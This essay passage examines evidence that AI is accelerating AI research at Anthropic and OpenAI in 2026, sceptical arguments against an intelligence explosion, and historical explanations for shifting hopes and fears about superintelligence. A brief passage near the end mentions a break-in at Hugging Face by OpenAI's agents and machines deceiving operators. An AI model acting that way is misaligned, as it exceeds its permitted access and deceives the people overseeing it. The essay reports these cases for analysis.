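Nobody thinks that Anthropic's research became 45 times as fast, because machines can write long-winded code, and people ask for programs they would once have done without when code takes little effort to produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used an earlier figure, from when Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher got done, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. That assumption is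 doubtful. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him, and only Claude checked his mathematics.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Any bias towards Claude in the ratings would inflate both figures, so the rise is more believable than the level, provided the bias was equal in both months.

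Choosing what to do next is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On most outside tests, models now score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models scored about 20 per cent in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later.

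OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met this goal, by its own measurements, and was making strong progress towards a full automated researcher by March 2028. It added that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with its counts of code and experiments.

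OpenAI reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents for every human working day. This figure measures running time, but it was promptly misreported as a measure of work done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, had a summary under the headline in which agents "do three days work" for every one that researchers do. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that an agent adds to the figure whether or not it discovers anything.

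### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the result instead of the activity. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

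METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers mentioned "signs of life".

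Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes the reasons for the 80 per cent guess.

A factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress that is twice as fast as before and plausibly due to AI. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The margin of error is too wide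 to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is much more alarming than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it:

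1. Computing power, which also makes models better, has not sped up. So software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two are about equally important, researchers must be working at the square of that rate, four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the figure may now have to be about ten.

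Cotra adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which she finds a surprisingly good match. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR (2026) noted in May when it criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Cotra's calculations also give sceptics some support. If researchers must work ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, then research depends heavily on something other than researchers, and additional AI researchers will face the same constraint. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

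The faster improvement may have a cause other than AI speeding up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

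Scores over a longer period should distinguish these explanations, because a single speed-up produces one steeper straight line, while a loop with r above 1 produces a line that keeps getting steeper. The line of Anthropic's scores has steepened once so far, which fits both. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and its reasons for attributing most of the later speed-up to AI are redacted.

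### The bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's pretraining results show a sharper acceleration. The company published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predicted unseen code from its own codebase after pretraining alone. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the models' perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

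Thirteen models are not many data points for fitting a line with a bend in it, and one company's code is a narrow test. The bend may also have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the curve should flatten when OpenAI has caught up. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems right because it relies on widely known facts about OpenAI.

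Broader measures of ability show no matching break. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text while working on a problem. If so, a model could predict text much better without doing much better on tasks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

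### The case for diminishing returns

Sceptics had made their case long before there was anything to measure. Walsh argued in 2016 that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then hardly at all. Like Chalmers, he gave the example of gains that halve with each generation. The problems may also get harder. Walsh quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote that the more scientists learn about the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Allen called this the "complexity brake".

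François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued from history in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet by his reckoning progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because each field gets harder and its members spend more time keeping up with each other. He also denied that intelligence sits in a brain that can be improved alone, since what people achieve depends on their surroundings and the knowledge they inherit.

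The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. More than ten years earlier, he had argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent probably takes more than twice the work. If it takes four times the work, r is 0.5 and each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the last.

Naam's version of the objection is the strongest because it concerns how much harder each improvement is than the last. Diminishing returns alone do not stop the loop. Even when r is 2, each doubling of software takes 41 per cent more work than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the workforce has doubled. As with Yudkowsky's doublings in 1996, the loop fades only if each doubling takes more than twice the work of the last. Chollet's history can't show whether that is true of AI, because human science never had a workforce that doubled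 whenever its results did. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did with the chess ratings.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi makes the most complete recent case that no intelligence explosion has begun. He counts "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He reports that experiments in self-improvement produce small gains for one or two cycles and then level off, and that people devised every major new design of 2023–2025. He finds no acceleration in progress. He also notes that research spending rose from $52 billion a year in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

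His graphs are weaker evidence than his history. Nobody can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. He calculated the "observed" curve with no bend from the growth of computing power, using a formula that always gives a smooth line, so it isn't a record of measured results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, and the Anthropic and OpenAI data show two later accelerations. Walsh's remark that people had made all the improvements to learning methods is out of date if Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. El Louadi's count of zero still holds in its strict sense, because nobody has shown a system that keeps improving itself without people. The new data also do not show whether r is above 1, so the central objection remains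 open.

### Why more data may not settle it

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together experts with opposing views to ask what evidence would change their minds. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, concluded that an intelligence explosion might be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out. The experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit new data into the view they already held.

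How people interpret the code figures depends on what they expect AI to do next. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making it instant at most doubles the researcher's output. The 90 per cent figure therefore need not worry someone who thinks AI will remain a coding tool, but those who expect AI to take over the other half next see it as most of the way to an explosion.

CSET still wanted better indicators, since outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Experiments would help more than counts. A company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power, or different numbers of AI researchers, and compare how much each team improved a model. This would test whether extra thinking can replace experiments, one of the assumptions the two sides disagree about.

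### Good news and alarm from the same figures

Measurement has made the conditional framing of the intelligence explosion more exact. Good's condition in 1965 was that the machine be docile, and nobody could say how to check that. Anthropic's policy includes a number, which outsiders can dispute and the company can get wrong.

The measurements have not settled whether the intelligence explosion is presented as a warning or a promise. OpenAI presents its figures alongside hopes for cheaper intelligence and automated safety researchers, then warns that these are not necessarily reasons to pursue rapid self-improvement. Anthropic published its own figures with a warning that small misalignments could compound "until we lose control of them", and The Decoder found the passage supporting an option to pause most striking. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development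 amid slowdown calls* (2026) presented METR's result in the context of calls for a slowdown. On the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith assumes that the explosion has begun and is mostly surprised by how little the world has changed.

These reactions can all be reasonable because the measurements are of speed. A reader who expects the research to produce cures will be glad that it is twice as fast, while one who expects a machine nobody can control has half as long to prepare. Chalmers had distinguished growing ability from the results people care about, and every figure here measures ability.

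A few measurements would help show how an intelligence explosion might end, such as whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that part midway through the visit, before METR had reached any conclusion.

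## Explanations for the swings, tested against the record

The dated documents show fairly well when people changed their minds about the intelligence explosion, but less clearly why. Scholars of religion, historians and critics of the technology industry have each offered reasons, usually after studying one group in one period. Four changes from different periods make a useful test, because a reason that is right about one of them may fail on the others:

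- **1998.** Good replaces "survival" with "extinction" in his old sentence about the ultraintelligent machine.
- **About 2001.** Yudkowsky and his institute turn from hurrying the singularity to making it safe.
- **After 2015.** The heads of AI companies warn of extinction, promise abundance and then ask for limits.
- **2026.** Senior scientists warn that an explosion could begin within a few years.

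A cause has to come before its effect, and it has to reach the person whose view changed. The dates alone rule out some of the explanations, because the proposed cause came after the change.

### An old story about the end of the world

Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Geraci found that in both, people feel out of place in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in it. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the trouble with the present world is that brains are slow, forgetful and mortal. People escape by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines, and live for ever in cyberspace. Moravec also expects later machines to simulate dead people accurately enough to bring them back.

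Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, points out that nearly all these authors reject the God of the Bible. Evolution takes his place in their books, and the happy ending is as certain as in Revelation.

Geraci also tried to find out how far the story had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, which a robotics website helped to advertise, 30 per cent had read at least one such book. When Kurzweil's Singularity University opened, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims. His evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how the promise reached the public than what researchers thought of it.

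His three elements describe only a happy ending. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add an unhappy one, "the violent end of humans". They also summarise the work of the anthropologist Beth Singler, who traces both the hope and the fear to anxiety. Singler watched transhumanists discuss an end to suffering at a conference in Britain, and studied a 2010 scare on LessWrong over "Roko's basilisk", an imagined superintelligence so devoted to human welfare that it punishes anyone who knew it was possible and did not help to build it. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future.

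If hope and fear have the same root, anxious periods should produce more of both. There is some sign of this. Effective accelerationism and the letter asking for a six-month pause appeared within about a year of each other. Müller and Bostrom's survey also found both stronger hopes and stronger fears at the conferences on general AI. But an anxiety that can lead to either doesn't explain why Yudkowsky moved from hope to fear around 2001.

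His change of mind even goes against the religious pattern. His views in 1996 were close to Geraci's description. He expected "Powers" who would be ethical "of course" and would handle everything else. By 2001 he had lost his certainty that a higher mind must be good, which was the part of his belief most like faith in God. In the ending he described in 2025, everyone dies and there is no new world. There is no new world in Good's 1998 note either.

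The company essays fit better, since several promise healed bodies and a transformed world. But in his 2024 essay, Amodei complained about people who talk about AI like prophets leading their followers to salvation, and he rejected the idea of a sudden singularity.

In the warnings of 2026, the outcome depends on what governments and companies do, whereas Geraci stresses that the outcome in his texts is fixed in advance. A defender of the religious reading could fairly answer that biblical warnings are sometimes conditional too. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, and God spared it after they repented. But if the religious pattern includes promises, warnings and conditional warnings, it fits almost every text in this history and can't explain why an author wrote one kind rather than another.

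### Does the resemblance count against the claim?

Some critics go further and treat the resemblance as a refutation. They call the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the event in which some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Eden complains that critics who use such labels dismiss the debate as illegitimate without answering the arguments.

He is right that a claim can sound religious and be true. Climate scientists also warn of a disaster that people can avoid by changing their ways, and measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature support their warning. Von Foerster's forecast of infinite population, which named a doomsday, failed because birth rates fell, not because of its apocalyptic title.

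*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, uses the comparison more carefully. It sets AI researchers beside climate scientists and evangelical Christians who expect the world to end soon. It argues that inherited religious stories may have led Toby Ord to overrate the danger from AI relative to climate change. This is possible, and a good reason to check his estimate. The same stories could also have made Kurzweil too confident of paradise. Geraci does not use the resemblance to refute anyone. He thinks these beliefs deserve public debate because they affect what people fund, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

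### When extinction became thinkable

The historian Thomas Moynihan argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that human extinction is a recent idea, distinct from apocalypse. Ancient myths describe many endings, but in none of them does a physical universe carry on without people. In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) explains that earlier thinkers could not take the idea seriously because they believed in an inherently moral cosmos and a "principle of plenitude". Under this principle, everything that can exist will exist, so no species could be lost for good. This changed during and after the Enlightenment because geologists found evidence of past catastrophes, students of population began to treat humanity as a single vulnerable species, and mathematicians learned to calculate with distant risks.

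Moynihan's distinction is a problem for reading all the warnings as religion. Good's "zombie world" of 1970 and the silent world in George Eliot's chapter of 1879 are both extinctions in Moynihan's sense, with no judge, survivors or purpose.

Probability also gave Bostrom a way into the subject that owed little to religion. Tyler Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, opens his review of Moynihan's book with an article that Bostrom published in 1999, as a doctoral student, on the "doomsday argument". The argument runs roughly as follows:

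1. Assume that you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live.
2. There is then a 95 per cent chance that you are not among the first 5 per cent.
3. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, there is a 95 per cent chance that the total will stay below 2 trillion.

Many philosophers reject the first step. Still, Bostrom was working on extinction as a probability puzzle in the same period that he was arguing with Yudkowsky over superintelligence.

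Harper argues that ideas about preventing extinction have a dark history. The career of J. B. S. Haldane, a British geneticist of the 1920s and 1930s, supports this. Haldane worried that humanity might go "the way of the dodo", and one of his remedies was to stop the least efficient 1 per cent of people from being born. This is a reason to scrutinize proposals for preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

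Moynihan's account explains why nobody wrote a warning like Good's in the Middle Ages, but it can't explain a change in 1998 or 2001, because by then the idea of extinction had been available for more than a century.

### Cold War danger and market optimism

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces the politics of transhumanism from the 1920s on, using published writings, one futurist's papers and the Extropians' archived emails. The first optimists in its account were socialists. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, imagined that enhanced people would leave for space and that Earth might become "a human zoo", run so cleverly that the people inside would not notice. He thought this separation would prevent the enhanced from dominating or killing everybody else.

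By the 1990s the hope had moved from scientific planning to the market. Transhumanists celebrated the victory of liberal capitalism in the Cold War, and Max More, who drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, thought free markets coordinated people better than any other system. Someone who trusts unplanned competition to produce good results has less reason to fear a world of competing machines. Bostrom, who trusted competition less, doubted that the "invisible hand" would preserve leisure and play, and he wanted states to cooperate against existential risks, if necessary by overriding a country's sovereignty.

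Taillandier describes a similar change in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, where she distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future. The conservative vision aims to preserve intelligence and civilisation over the long term. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), whose title borrows from Yudkowsky's essay, describes three ideas of what will bring that future about: the free individual, the market, and a rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. These visions also existed side by side, though her titles suggest a sequence. Max More still trusted the market while Bostrom was writing about extinction.

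The record only partly supports the idea that market optimism kept fear away until the boom ended. It fits Yudkowsky, who wrote in April 2001 that he was no longer sure a superintelligence would be kind. By then American technology shares had lost more than half their value since their peak in March 2000. But den Otter wanted delay and Bostrom wanted safeguards in 1998, during the boom, and Joy's essay came out within weeks of the peak.

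Politics explains the remedies people proposed better than it explains their fears. Max More distrusted governments and proposed a principle for resisting restrictions on technology, while Bostrom, who was more willing to rely on states, asked for regulation. Yudkowsky changed his mind about machines before he changed his remedy. In 2001 he still expected engineers to solve the problem, and he did not publicly call for a worldwide halt until 2023.

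The Cold War is harder to interpret, because danger made Good more eager to build the machine. In 1965 he thought people might not survive without it. Danger seems to encourage people to hope that a machine will rescue them. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 1998 about the danger of nanotechnology, and Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States must get to superintelligence before China.

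This may help explain Good's change of mind. In 1965 he weighed the danger of not having the machine against the danger of having it. By 1998 the Cold War was over, which reduced the danger that had justified building the machine but not the danger from the machine itself. Good's note supports this reading a little, since he described the old sentence as his words "during the Cold War". But the reason he gave was "international competition", and the end of the Cold War apparently had not reassured him about it.

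Politics may also have affected the companies. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, when governments were preparing a summit on AI safety. By the time he published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about opportunity. Altman's change in tone fits the change in politics, though OpenAI also had much more to sell by then.

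### Did the transhumanists find safety useful?

Mollie Gleiberman argues in *Effective Altruism* (2023) that the turn to safety was partly a strategy. In this working paper, written while she was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". By the late 1990s, she writes, the Extropians' libertarian optimism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted universities and governments to take them seriously. She relies mainly on a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to accept regulation and concentrate on making new technologies safe, because this would win public support. Gleiberman calls this method "inoculation", meaning that people who admit their project's flaws early leave critics with less to attack.

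This explanation doesn't fit the dates of the change around 2001. Hughes wrote his paper a year after Yudkowsky's revision and more than three years after Bostrom asked for safeguards. Bostrom made that request in an email to other enthusiasts, so he wasn't trying to impress a government.

Another document that Gleiberman quotes fits her theory even less well. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It told them that AI smarter than people could solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger. The institute's founder was already worried about AI, yet it appealed to donors with the benefits, which is hard to explain if fear was a fundraising device.

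Gleiberman is more convincing about later years, when money for AI safety became plentiful. Bell and Taillandier cite a figure of more than $300 million since 2015. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, so that a newcomer may find a career, an audience and shared assumptions in the same place, and that members then carry their ideas into companies, universities and government.

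None of this existed on that scale in 2001, and Good never belonged to it. It does help explain why, by 2023, people were ready to draft an open letter within eight days of GPT-4's release. A field that employs people to study a danger will publish more warnings about it even if the danger stays the same, so the number of warnings is weak evidence about the danger.

If the safety community were the main source of fear, the warnings of 2026 should have come mostly from its members. Hubinger fits that explanation, since his job is to study how AI could go wrong. But Hinton and Andrew Barto became known for their work on neural networks and reinforcement learning, and Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the 2009 panel that doubted an intelligence explosion. These three could have learned their arguments from the safety community, but they didn't owe their careers to it.

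### TESCREAL and its critics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a broader explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through the universe, the rationalists are the community around LessWrong, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the wish to build general AI comes from the same tradition. In a 2025 Tribune interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres said that ideas from the 1990s and early 2000s are still "very formative", and gave Altman's talk of the singularity as an example.

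James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected to the label in 2023, when Torres was already using it in public. They thought it portrayed groups with different politics as a conspiracy and ignored the left-wing tradition of thinking about the future. Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that it hides disagreements among the people it covers.

The history in *Cosmos-Politanism* partly supports each side. Haldane and Bernal were socialists, as Hughes and Sennesh would expect, and both also favoured some form of eugenics. But neither the views of earlier thinkers nor a religious pattern settles what the people they influenced believe.

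Gebru and Torres make a persuasive case for continuity, since the same people keep turning up, from the Extropians' list to Oxford and the AI companies. But their label can't explain the swings, because it fits these people both before and after they changed their minds. It covered Yudkowsky in 1996, when he wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, and still does now that he wants the world to stop. It also covers both Andreessen's allies and many of the people they attack. Good's 1965 paper also predates most of the seven movements.

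### Becker and the "kept futurists"

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, blames the industry's leaders more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review by Milan Ćirković (2026), quotes his phrase "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists". Becker thinks most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. On this view, stories of paradise and of extinction both serve the industry, because both make its products look like the most important thing in the world.

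Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while wanting to restrain the companies that pursue it. These positions are consistent, because people can do a great deal of damage while pursuing something impossible, as when kings lost money paying alchemists to make gold.

Ćirković has a better point about funding. Becker acknowledges a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose money also came from a rich industrialist, so by his own standard he is "kept" too. Almost everyone who writes about AI for a living has an employer or funder with an interest in the subject. An author's funding is a reason to check their claims, but readers can't tell from the funding alone whether those claims are true.

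If Becker is right, what company heads say should follow what their companies need. Zuckerberg's 2025 essay fits almost perfectly, because the good future it describes matches Meta's business plan. Altman's first warning doesn't fit, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed. His November 2026 proposal is mixed evidence, because limits might slow OpenAI down but would also bind its competitors.

### Some people changed their minds because of an argument

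Perhaps people changed their views because they met a good objection and accepted it. If so, the objection should come before the change, and they should give it as a reason.

Yudkowsky's change around 2001 comes close to this. In December 1998 he rejected Bostrom's objection that a mind can know what is good without being motivated to do it. Twenty-eight months later he conceded much of it, admitting that he had been too sure a superintelligence would be ethical. The delay is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people seldom give up a cherished belief while arguing about it.

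Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) shows how an argument can lead someone from haste to caution without changing their values. He estimated that each second's delay in settling nearby galaxies prevents more than 10²⁹ future human lives, which is a strong reason to hurry. He argued that avoiding extinction matters even more, because extinction loses the entire future and delay loses only the first part of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that anyone who cares about all those lives should first "Minimize existential risk!" A transhumanist could accept this conclusion and keep the same hopes for the posthuman future.

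Yudkowsky's change of plan probably contributed too. Eden's distinction between machines that overtake people and people who enhance themselves suggests that fear should grow when someone gives up on enhancement. In 1996 Yudkowsky had put AI last on his list of practical tasks, but two years later he expected a machine to come first, so he had to ask what a separate mind would want.

The people who came after Yudkowsky may have picked up the fear more casually. According to a magazine report, Maisonneuve (2010), he had passed on his "worrier ethos, or at least its rhetoric" at the Singularity Institute. When somebody described an alarming new scenario, a fellow would say something like "Oh, now I'm really beginning to worry." The reporter evidently couldn't tell how much of this was conviction and how much was the institute's way of talking.

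Arguments explain the other cases less well. Good's reason in 1998, competition between countries, was already an old argument. More and Goertzel knew the case for disaster as well as anybody but did not accept it. Altman recommended Bostrom's book in 2015, then described the intelligence explosion as a promise ten years later without publishing a refutation of the book. Researchers' views of Good's loop hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the arguments were easy to find by then.

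### Does fear grow as the machine gets closer?

People find distant dangers easy to ignore, so we might expect them to worry more when they think smarter-than-human machines will arrive sooner. Hinton is the best example. He kept working on AI while he thought such machines were decades away, and left Google when he no longer believed that.

The same explanation fails badly for Good. He had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but when he wrote his warning, the century had two years left and there was no sign of such a machine. The explanation also fails for Butler, who was frightened by steam engines in 1863.

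The young Yudkowsky was not frightened by a near date either. In 2000 he was aiming for 2010 at the latest, and the short deadline made him hurry. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 is now within three years, and he remains cheerful. Altman thought superhuman machines were a threat to humanity when they were far off, but called the singularity gentle once he believed it had started.

The surveys by AI Impacts allow a more direct check. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved much closer, yet the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell. Support for safety research, however, rose between 2016 and 2023. A closer date seems to make people want something done, whether they expect a good outcome or a bad one. This would also explain why both the accelerationists and the campaigners for a pause became louder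 when chatbots improved.

By 2026 people were also reacting to what machines had actually done. Chan and colleagues could cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, while Good and the Extropians had to imagine how a machine might deceive its operators. Such evidence can frighten someone who hasn't changed their forecast of when an intelligence explosion will happen, so it is a separate cause from the belief that it is near, though the two arrived together. Both help to explain why people who gave warnings in 2026 asked for auditors, incident reports and limits on training, when Good in 1970 had asked for an association to think about the matter.

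### The four cases side by side

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits each change. It omits Moynihan's explanation because the idea of extinction was available in all four cases.

| Explanation | Good, 1998 | Transhumanists, about 2001 | Companies after 2015 | Warnings of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious pattern | Poor | Fits the earlier hope, not the change | Partial | Weak |
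| Political setting | Partial | Fits the remedies better than the fear | Partial | Partial |
| Institutions and money | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial |
| Better arguments | Poor, the argument was old | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Nearness and new evidence | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good |

The companies' swings are the hardest to assign to one cause, because their leaders changed direction quickly and several times. Altman went from warning to promise to a request for limits in under twelve years. Amodei published his essays on his hopes and on the risks 15 months apart, although he had held both views throughout and mostly changed which one he wrote about. Religious traditions and political philosophies don't change that fast, but a company's need for money, the government it deals with and the behaviour of its latest model can all change within a year, and all did in 2025 and 2026. Nobody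 outside the companies can yet separate the effects of these three changes. Private documents such as Altman's 2015 email to Musk would help more than further essays.
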